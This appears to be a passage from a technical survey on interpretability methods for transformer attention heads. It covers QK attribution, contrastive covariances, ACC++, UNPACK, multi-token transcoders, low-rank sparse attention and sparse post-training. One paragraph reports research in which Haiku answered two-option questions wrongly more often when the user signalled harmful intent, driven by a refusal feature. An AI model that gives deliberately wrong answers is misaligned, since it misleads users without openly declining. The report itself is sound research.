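Luger and colleagues found that one of Haiku's answer-selection heads uses different features on different texts. The examples on which it was most active included sentiment classification and dialogues between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case, a key feature marked some content as relevant, and a query feature indicated that the model was about to produce that content. The query feature for multiple choice was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. Yet the head's key matrix maps several of the "relevant content" features to nearly the same direction, although they are almost orthogonal in the residual stream. "Correct answer" therefore accurately describes what the head matched on the World War II prompt, but it is too narrow to describe the head in general.

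### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the question says red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the color of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. In the graph, a feature for plausible properties of things contributed to "Yes", and a feature for discordant statements contributed to "No". Both features received strong input from broadly similar features on "banana", so the source features alone couldn't explain the different answers.

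One group of heads, which the paper calls concordance heads, carried the edge for yellow, and a different group, the discordance heads, carried it for red. Both groups attend from the color to "banana". Pairing yellow with banana raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while pairing red with banana does the opposite. The QK circuits therefore make the comparison, and each group's OV circuit outputs the result.

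On the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature in these heads' queries and added a "red" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer flipped to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one failure is enough to reject it.

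The same heads seem to check sums. On "18+5=23?", they attend from "23" to "5", and a feature for numbers that are five apart interacts with "5" to raise the concordance heads' scores. If the sum is 18+6, the same feature interacts with "6" and raises the discordance heads' scores instead. The model can apparently recognize that 23 is wrong for 18+6 without computing 24. Two examples are too few to show what other properties these heads can check.

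This case is the best argument for head loadings, because the original graphs sum over all heads in each edge. A graph with frozen patterns would show "banana" features contributing to the answer on both prompts and leave out the comparison between the banana and its color.

### Matching sounds and rejecting members of a set

In literal induction, a query feature for "the current token is X" matches a key feature for "the token after X". In the head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", Luger and colleagues found that a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. They also found heads that match words across languages, match antonyms, or match "aunt" with "uncle". All of these can count as induction on features instead of tokens.

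The head that attends from a country to the foreign city in a list works by suppressing attention to the country's own cities. Luger and colleagues computed the head's query vectors for countries and key vectors for cities, then subtracted each group's mean. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are similar (+0.17), so the head's query and key matrices turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

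The foreign city gets a high attention weight mainly because the other cities have low scores. If four domestic cities each have a score of −3 and the foreign city has a score of 0, the foreign city's weight is $1/(1 + 4e^{-3})$, or 0.83. Listing the feature pairs behind its score of 0 might reveal nothing of interest, because its weight is explained by the feature pairs that make the other four scores negative.

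### Explaining a score and explaining a pattern

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that QK attribution explains attention scores, not the attention pattern. They can inspect the terms for every key, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to identify which inhibition matters.

In the worked table, the key-side bias contributes 1.1 to the score of "Sally", more than a fifth of the total, but it has almost no effect on the pattern because all the keys share it. Sorting the table by size would put the 0.5 from the two biases above several terms that do affect the pattern.

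An obvious remedy is to explain the difference between two scores:

$$s_{ij} - s_{ik} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j - x_k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

This difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two weights. The key-side bias cancels, as does any feature equally active on both tokens. If "visiting" has a score of 1.5, the score for "Sally" is 3.5 higher, which makes the weight on "Sally" 33 times as large.

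We still have to choose the other token for the comparison. Comparing "Sally" with another name in the text would show why the head attends to this name rather than that one, while comparing it with an attention sink would show why the head is active at all. In a multiple-choice question, the other options are natural tokens to compare with, but ordinary text often has no obvious alternative.

We could instead compare a token with all the others at once. If a feature pair contributes $t_m$ to the score of each token $m$, we can delete the pair from every score and recompute the softmax. This gives the exact effect of one pair, but the separate effects of several pairs don't sum to their joint effect. For small contributions, the logarithm of token $j$'s weight falls by about $t_j - \sum_m a_m t_m$, the pair's contribution at $j$ minus its attention-weighted average. If token $j$ already has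 nearly all the weight, the average almost equals $t_j$ and the difference is close to zero. The pair then looks unimportant because of saturation, as important keys do in attribution patching. Comparing token $j$ with one chosen competitor avoids this problem.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case in which competition between keys changed the model's answers. Haiku answered all of 129 two-option questions correctly, but only 48.1% of them when a preceding statement suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. The "correct answer" feature was still usually more active on the right option, but the answer-selection heads often attended to the wrong one. A refusal feature in these heads' queries interacted negatively with harm-detection features in the keys, at 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. The refusal feature barely interacted with the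 "correct answer" feature.

Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right option did not reliably help, but adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. This addition lowers the wrong option's score, so the right option can gain attention even though nothing about it has changed. Anthropic calls these results preliminary and notes that error terms also interact with the refusal feature in ways it has not worked out.

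Such competition seems to be common even in simple heads. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studies output features of individual heads in GPT-2 Small. Some of these features follow rules such as "a Canadian city, then later *speaks*, promotes *English*". In an absence rule, "Montreal" instead attracts the head's attention and keeps the output feature inactive. Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of the features had absence rules. An analyst who reads only the examples that activate a feature will miss these rules, because they describe texts on which the feature is inactive. When a text contains both promoting and suppressing tokens, the output can depend on which are more numerous.

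Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate from the weights alone how each feature would change the next layer's queries and keys. They apply a softmax across key features because a raw score alone doesn't show whether a feature would outscore the others for a given query. This helps compare features, but in an actual text the softmax is applied across tokens, each with many active features.

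Luger and colleagues mention that a head could attend to A if A is present and otherwise to B, by scoring A higher. Their method would miss this rule because the feature pairs behind B's score are the same whether or not A is present. They examined only one pair of tokens at a time, so they don't know how often heads do this.

### Contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, build a comparison between keys into the method and need no trained dictionary. They first choose a property, such as belonging to the category that a prompt asks about. For many queries $q$, they collect keys $k^+$ that have the property and keys $k^-$ that don't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Then they compute

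$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big].$$

When both terms use the same queries, $\Delta C$ equals the average of $q\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$, so whatever the two kinds of key have in common cancels out. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the query and key directions through which the head matches the property. The number of large singular values shows how many directions the head uses.

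Lee and colleagues tested this on small attention heads trained to match two known variables. The method recovered the right number of directions for each variable as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. In smaller heads, the variables shared dimensions and the method could not separate them.

The method was then applied to heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. It needed only one direction for each of five categories. Swapping the keys' components along these directions moved much more attention from an item in the requested category to one outside it than swapping components along random directions did. But it didn't move all the attention, so the heads must also use something else.

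Another test used prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held one of them. A head can find the right box by the object's place in the order or by its identity. The order component usually had two or three directions, and the identity component had nine or ten. Changing either component moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it.

The same directions can split an attention score into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. Where the two sets of directions overlap, the shared part counts toward whichever property is calculated first. In Lee and colleagues' example, a considerable part of the scores remains unexplained. The main limitation is that a researcher must know which property to look for. Comparing fruits with animals, for example, could not have revealed that a head also matches order.

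### Attention-causal communication

The singular value decomposition of a head's own weights, $W_{QK}$, also gives pairs of query and key directions to examine. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that as Pythia trained, fewer of these directions generally accounted for a head's preference for a token.

Attention-causal communication (ACC) uses these directions to find which earlier components made a head attend to a token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces an improved version, ACC++. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components and projects each output onto each singular direction. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the signals by integrated gradients of the actual attention weight, then removes them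 one by one, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for each head that sent a signal produces a circuit for the prompt.

The first version, before ACC++, measured how far a token's score exceeded the average of the others. This linear measure removes terms shared by all keys, but it also counts tokens that receive almost no attention. Suppose 900 of 1,000 competing tokens already have almost no weight, and a signal lowers their scores by 2. The measure rises by 1.8, while the attention pattern hardly changes. ACC++ uses the full softmax, which gives such a signal almost no credit.

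This shrank the average circuit on the "Mary and John" task from 205 components to 85 in GPT-2 Small and from 688 to 87 in Gemma 2 2B. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe the signals and a judge test each description on new text. By their criterion, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The criterion requires only that a description fit the signal's strongest examples better than random text, so some of the descriptions that passed may be vague.

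In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for individual prompts fall into two groups, depending on whether the indirect object is the first or second name. If it is second, four heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and a Name Mover head attends to it because of this mark. If it is first, the same Name Mover head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Averaging over both kinds of prompt would mix the two mechanisms, so this result depends on having a separate circuit for each prompt.

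ACC++ works on the original model and needs only one forward pass, but it treats the output of an MLP as a starting point and doesn't trace what caused it. The threshold for the attention weight is also a rule of thumb.

### Credit through queries, keys and values

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen and colleagues propose UNPACK, a method that keeps the attention weights fixed but still gives credit to the components that produced them. It works backwards from a logit. When credit reaches a head, UNPACK divides it among the attended tokens according to what each contributed to the output. It then splits each token's share equally among a query branch, a key branch and a value branch. Within a branch, each earlier component gets credit in proportion to its contribution to the score or value.

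Suppose a token's share is 0.6, split equally among three branches so that each gets 0.2. If a previous-token head supplied 3 of the 5 units of the score on the key side, the head gets three fifths of the key branch's 0.2, or 0.12. CP-LRP, which also holds the attention weights constant, would give the head nothing for its effect on the key.

The method also produces interaction scores, which measure how strongly one component can influence another. For attention, the score is the standard deviation of the component's contributions across keys, because an equal contribution to every key can't affect the pattern. Chen and colleagues compared these scores with ablations in five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed a component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLPs, and measured the rise in perplexity. Within layers, the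 rank correlations between the scores and the rise in perplexity were 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

They also checked whether UNPACK could find the known links in GPT-2 Small's "Mary and John" circuit. For each receiving head, they ranked the earlier heads by credit, excluding the first layer. The table gives the median rank of the highest-ranked head of the expected kind.

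| Link | Branch | Median rank | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition to Name Mover | Query | 1 | 100% |
| S-Inhibition to Name Mover | Key | 10 | 48% |
| Duplicate-token to S-Inhibition | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction to S-Inhibition | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token to induction | Key | 3 | 98% |

Wang and colleagues had established these links by path patching. UNPACK doesn't need a second prompt, and it ranks the S-Inhibition heads first in the Name Movers' query branch and much lower in the key branch.

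The ranking looks worse if it includes the first layer, whose components receive a lot of credit on every prompt. To test whether this credit was related to the task, Chen and colleagues compared the prompts with similar ones in which no name was repeated. On the new prompts, the heads from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the first-layer components appeared just as often. The first-layer components seem to receive credit regardless of the task, so high credit alone doesn't show that a component matters for it. Checking this requires a suitable comparison prompt, which some tasks don't have.

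The way UNPACK assigns credit may contribute to this problem. The interaction scores ignore contributions shared by all keys, but the query and key branches divide up the raw score, so a component that raised every score equally would get credit for a pattern it didn't affect. UNPACK also splits credit equally among three branches by convention, so a previous-token head that attended purely by position would still pass two thirds of its credit to queries and keys.

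### Too many pairs, errors and several heads

Luger and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features, which could form 100 trillion pairs. Even the 10,000 or so pairs behind a single score are too many to inspect one by one. Friedman and colleagues start with the 100 key features that most promote a given output and keep the 100 best-matching query features for each, which leaves 10,000 pairs. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* instead learns which pairs to keep, on the assumption that most of the others add only noise that hardly affects the pattern.

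That assumption needs testing for each head, because small terms can add up. With random signs, 10,000 terms of about 0.01 each typically sum to about 1 in magnitude, enough to change the ratio between two weights by a factor of 2.7. If the signs mostly agree, the sum can be far larger. A list of the ten largest terms should therefore include the share of the score they explain or, better, the share of the difference between two scores.

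Errors in the dictionary affect the score twice, once through the query and once through the key. If the features reproduced 80% of what a head reads from each of the query and key tokens, the pairs of features would account for only 64% of the score.

A single head may also be the wrong unit to explain. Kamath and colleagues had to steer many heads at once to stop Haiku from repeating "Sally". Conversely, Luger and colleagues describe an early head that does three unrelated jobs. It connects the two tokens of a year, connects the parts of a long word, and attends from one line break to the previous one. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for each job, so an analyst can treat the jobs separately.

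A behaviour that is clear only when several heads are added together would be harder to explain. Luger and colleagues suspect that language models contain such behaviours but know of no confirmed example. Head loadings would list the heads involved, and QK attribution would give a separate table of feature pairs for each head, but neither method combines the tables into one explanation.

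## Trained replacements that make attention patterns easier to explain

Attention heads are hard to explain because thousands of feature pairs can contribute to one attention score, and several heads may jointly copy one piece of information. Researchers can instead train a substitute with simpler parts. Multi-token transcoders keep the original attention patterns and simplify only the information that heads move between tokens. Attention replacement layers, QK diagonalization and low-rank sparse attention are also meant to explain how the patterns form. Sparse post-training changes the model itself so that its heads attend to fewer tokens.

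### Multi-token transcoders

An MLP transcoder processes one token at a time, so it can't represent information moving between tokens. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, extended transcoders to do this. In their multi-token transcoder, an encoder detects features at each source token, an attention step moves the activations to later tokens, and a decoder writes the result there. Each feature $f$ has its own attention pattern, a mixture of the original heads' patterns:

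$$P^f_{ij} = \sum_h \ell_{f,h}\, A^h_{ij}, \qquad z'_{i,f} = \sum_j P^f_{ij}\, z_{j,f}.$$

Here $z_{j,f}$ is the feature's activation at the source and $z'_{i,f}$ is its activation at the destination. The loadings $\ell_{f,h}$ are learned in training and are then the same for every prompt. Suppose a feature has activation 2 at "Sally" and a loading of 0.5 on each of two heads, which attend from the last token to "Sally" with weights 0.8 and 0.4. The feature's weight on "Sally" is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$, so it reaches the last token with activation $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$.

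Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Others perform induction and rely mostly on known induction heads. Loadings can be negative, and many features add the current token and subtract the previous one, though it is unclear why.

Features with similar loadings often had related functions, such as predicting delimiters or doing induction in code. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, rather than dividing into many small groups for narrow rules and a few large ones for general copying.

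A multi-token transcoder shows what information moves between which tokens, but not why the heads attended there. Sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention layers don't explain this, because the heads have already applied their attention weights to produce those outputs. They also show a feature only at the token that receives it, and the heads that produce it vary from prompt to prompt. Adding these autoencoders to attribution graphs showed the layer and token where each attention step took place, but Jermyn and colleagues found this only moderately useful because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph.

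### Behaviours spread over several heads

To test whether single behaviours depend on several heads, Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature of a multi-token transcoder to one head. At equal error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also attended more often between tokens with no apparent connection, as we would expect if other heads normally cancel or outweigh one head's irrelevant attention. Jermyn and colleagues consider the result moderate evidence for attention superposition, the hypothesis that one behaviour can involve several heads while each head takes part in several behaviours.

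They found signs of the same thing across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained jointly on the values of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. However, both layers compute their values from the residual stream, and much of its content may persist from layer 4 to layer 10. A joint autoencoder can represent that content with one feature instead of two, even if the heads in the two layers do unrelated things with it, so this result is weaker evidence than the single-head test.

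### Attention replacement layers

Jermyn and colleagues' most ambitious attempt was the attention replacement layer, which receives the same input as an original layer and learns to produce the same output with many more heads. To keep each head simple, they penalized it by

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

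This penalty is attractive because it favours splitting up heads that combine unrelated rules while keeping induction heads whole. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.75 and every direction a circuit uses has a singular value of 1. A head with four unrelated rules, such as "after *keep … in*, predict *mind*", uses four directions in each circuit and has a penalty of $(4 \times 4)^{0.75} = 8$. Splitting it into four heads with one rule each reduces the total penalty to 4. An induction head with four matching directions and four copying directions also has a penalty of 8, but any match can go with any copied content, so splitting it into single rules would take 16 heads and raise the total penalty to 16.

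The trained layers contained heads for specific rules and heads that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that poor optimization was to blame. They had trouble running large numbers of heads efficiently, had many settings to choose, and lacked a clear measure for comparing versions. They think the method can probably be made to work, though not easily, and moved on to simpler experiments.

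### QK diagonalization

One of those experiments, QK diagonalization, models only the attention pattern. One encoder turns a head's queries into features and another does the same for its keys. Each query feature interacts with just one key feature:

$$\hat s_{ij} = \sum_f u_f(q_i)\, w_f(k_j).$$

A softmax turns these scores into a pattern, and training reduces the difference between this pattern and the original. With a hundred active features on the query side and a hundred on the key side, each score has at most a hundred terms, far fewer than in QK attribution.

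The dot product of a query and a key already has this form, with one term for each entry of the two vectors. For a head whose vectors have 64 entries, the new features simplify the dot product only if far fewer than 64 are active. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to reduce the normalized squared error of the patterns to about 0.25 with so few active features.

In almost every variant, roughly 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect, however many features were available. When one set of features served all the heads in a layer, the remaining features tended to cancel out, with half raising scores and half lowering them. The induction features were usually easy to interpret, and some matched surnames, syllables starting with C or K, or words for directions.

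Jermyn and colleagues suspect that one direction on each side is too few to describe how heads match tokens, so they turned to features with several directions. In the box experiment by Lee and colleagues, heads used nine or ten directions to match an object's identity, which supports this suspicion.

### Low-rank sparse attention

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) allows many directions for matching but only one for copying. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained thousands of small heads to reproduce the output of one attention layer. Each head reads a single number from every token, averages these numbers with its attention weights, and writes the result along a single direction:

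$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_V \cdot x_j), \qquad o_i = z_i\, w_O.$$

At each token, only the heads with the largest $z_i$ contribute to the output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 original heads of a layer, and 64 of them are active per token. Each group of 64 Lorsa heads shares its query and key weights, so a layer has only 96 different patterns on a given text. An analyst therefore can't explain one head's pattern separately from the other 63 heads in its group, even when those heads have no clear connection to it.

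In one comparison, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the original layer's output unexplained. Performance fell sharply when He and colleagues gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original heads, which is further evidence that matching queries to keys takes many directions.

Many Lorsa heads are narrower versions of known types. One in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". Its keys respond to a "you" that follows a word such as "thank" or "with", and its queries respond when the preceding word appears again. In Llama 3.1 8B, three heads fetch the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way.

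To measure interpretability more systematically, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe Lorsa heads and attention-output features, then predict their behaviour from the descriptions. In 24 comparisons across layers, Lorsa did better in 6 and worse in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference.

They also traced each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M back to the original heads. For about half of them, a single original head supplied over 90% of the output. About a quarter needed two original heads to reach 90%, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more. The paper's main text gives a lower figure, with only about 25% of behaviours spread over several heads, but both figures support attention superposition.

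Most Lorsa heads never became active, which wastes much of the computation. OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group that developed Lorsa, lists a later finding in its *Llamascopium* software that such features are inactive because attention outputs have low rank, meaning that the outputs vary along relatively few directions.

### Complete replacement models

OpenMOSS introduced a complete replacement model in February 2026 by combining Lorsa with MLP transcoders. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could compute graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* displays Lorsa heads as nodes next to the transcoder features. For each Lorsa head, it lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, both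 individually and in pairs. For a prompt like "Aunt Sally", such a graph could in principle show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which a graph with frozen patterns leaves out.

Neither page reports how closely the replacement matches Qwen3-1.7B. The figure of about 11% from He and colleagues doesn't measure this, because it describes one attention layer given its normal input. If every layer is replaced and no error terms correct the result, each layer also receives errors from earlier layers.

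In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the same combination to Leela Chess Zero, a model that reads a chessboard as 64 tokens, one for each square. Because chess has exact rules, they could check their descriptions by computer. For example, one Lorsa head is active on squares that the player's own bishop can reach, and takes its information from the bishop's square. This description was correct for 98.7% of the head's activations, and the head was active in 85.8% of the cases that fit the description.

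Three chess players also rated how consistent the activations were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Lorsa heads averaged 3.73, transcoder features 4.15 and the model's own MLP neurons 2.05. The players couldn't see which squares the Lorsa heads attended to, so the test may understate how interpretable these heads are.

### Sparse post-training

In December 2025, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* took a different approach. Draye, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models to use as few query–key pairs as possible. They multiplied each attention weight by a gate $g_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1:

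$$o_i = W_O \sum_j g_{ij} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \Pr(g_{ij} = 1) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(q_i \cdot k_j).$$

The gates act after the softmax, and the model does not scale up the remaining weights. If a head's scores are low enough to close every gate, the head can therefore write nothing without needing an attention sink.

Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the loss close to a chosen target.

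| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Corresponding rise in perplexity | 2% | 4% |
| Query–key pairs still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Text length in training (tokens) | 64 | 512 |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets. On a text of 64 tokens, the average GPT-2 head uses fewer than ten query–key pairs. Performance drops only slightly on average, and OLMo largely kept its benchmark scores. The drop may be larger for retrieval, though, and 64-token texts hardly test retrieval over long distances.

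The sparse models were much easier to analyze. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and counted how many query–key pairs and heads accounted for 90% of an edge's attribution. On average over ten graphs, the sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. For the edges from "large" to "small" in the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution in the sparse version, compared with more than forty in the original. Computing the attributions for one graph took minutes instead of hours, because closed gates contribute exactly zero.

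Patching experiments gave similar results. When GPT-2 had to copy a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse version's preference for the right letter, while the original needed 61. On other tasks, the sparse model's circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The original model therefore seems to spread its computation over more heads than its performance requires.

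The transcoders had replacement scores above 80%. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines this score as the fraction of influence from the input tokens to the output logit that avoids error nodes. The graphs still use frozen patterns, and sparsity does not remove the pattern effect. If an intervention changes a query or key, gates can open or close, and a frozen pattern will not reflect those changes.

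### Whether a replacement uses the same mechanism

A replacement may produce the right output differently from the original. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this objection to the researcher Chris Olah and warns that an explanation based on the replacement may fail on unfamiliar data.

The objection is especially serious for Lorsa, because its training compares only outputs, not patterns. He and colleagues trained a version with its query and key weights fixed at the original model's values. It left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.2% for a version that started from those weights and could change them. They conclude that Lorsa learns something the original weights do not contain. But the difference is small, so the outputs only weakly constrain which patterns Lorsa learns, and reproducing the outputs well is weak evidence that the patterns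 are right.

Experiments on the original model provide better evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation from a replacement model applies first to the replacement, but that effects measured in the original's output are a partly independent check. Lin, Jin and colleagues did this kind of check by subtracting a feature's contribution from the chess model's residual stream, letting the later layers recompute, and measuring how the probability of a move changed.

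Changing a Lorsa head's output tests whether the vector the head writes has the expected effect. It can't show why the head attended where it did, because the change comes after the attention step. For example, removing the output of the "you" head after "thank" should make the model less likely to predict "you", whether the head matched the two occurrences of "thank" or attended a fixed number of tokens back.

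He et al. measured which features shape a Lorsa head's attention by removing features from its input and recomputing its pattern. The result therefore describes the replacement rather than the original heads. A stronger test would remove the same feature from the original heads' queries or keys and check whether their attention changes as predicted. Kamath et al. did this for the heads that attend to "Sally", though they did not use a replacement for attention.

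QK diagonalization compares patterns directly, which is a stricter requirement than matching outputs. But when attention is saturated, a replacement can closely match the original pattern and still respond differently to a change in scores. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.99999 in the original and 0.999 in the replacement. If the token's score falls by 8 in both, its weight drops to 0.97 in the original and 0.25 in the replacement. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* mentions Jacobian matching as a remedy for transcoders. This method penalizes differences between the derivatives of the original and the replacement. It would help little here because both derivatives are close to zero.

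People can use the model produced by sparse post-training directly, in which case there is no gap between the replacement and the model of interest. The objection still applies if we use the sparse model to understand the original. Draye and colleagues trained the sparse model to match the original's outputs, but the reduction from 61 heads to 9 suggests that the mechanism changed at least in part.

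*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a way to tie a simple model more closely to an existing one. The method trains a transformer with few non-zero weights together with "bridges", linear maps that convert between its activations and those of the existing model. Training requires models that combine layers from both to predict text well. This is a stronger condition than matching the final output, since the two models have to agree at every bridge. They could still compute the same result differently between bridges.
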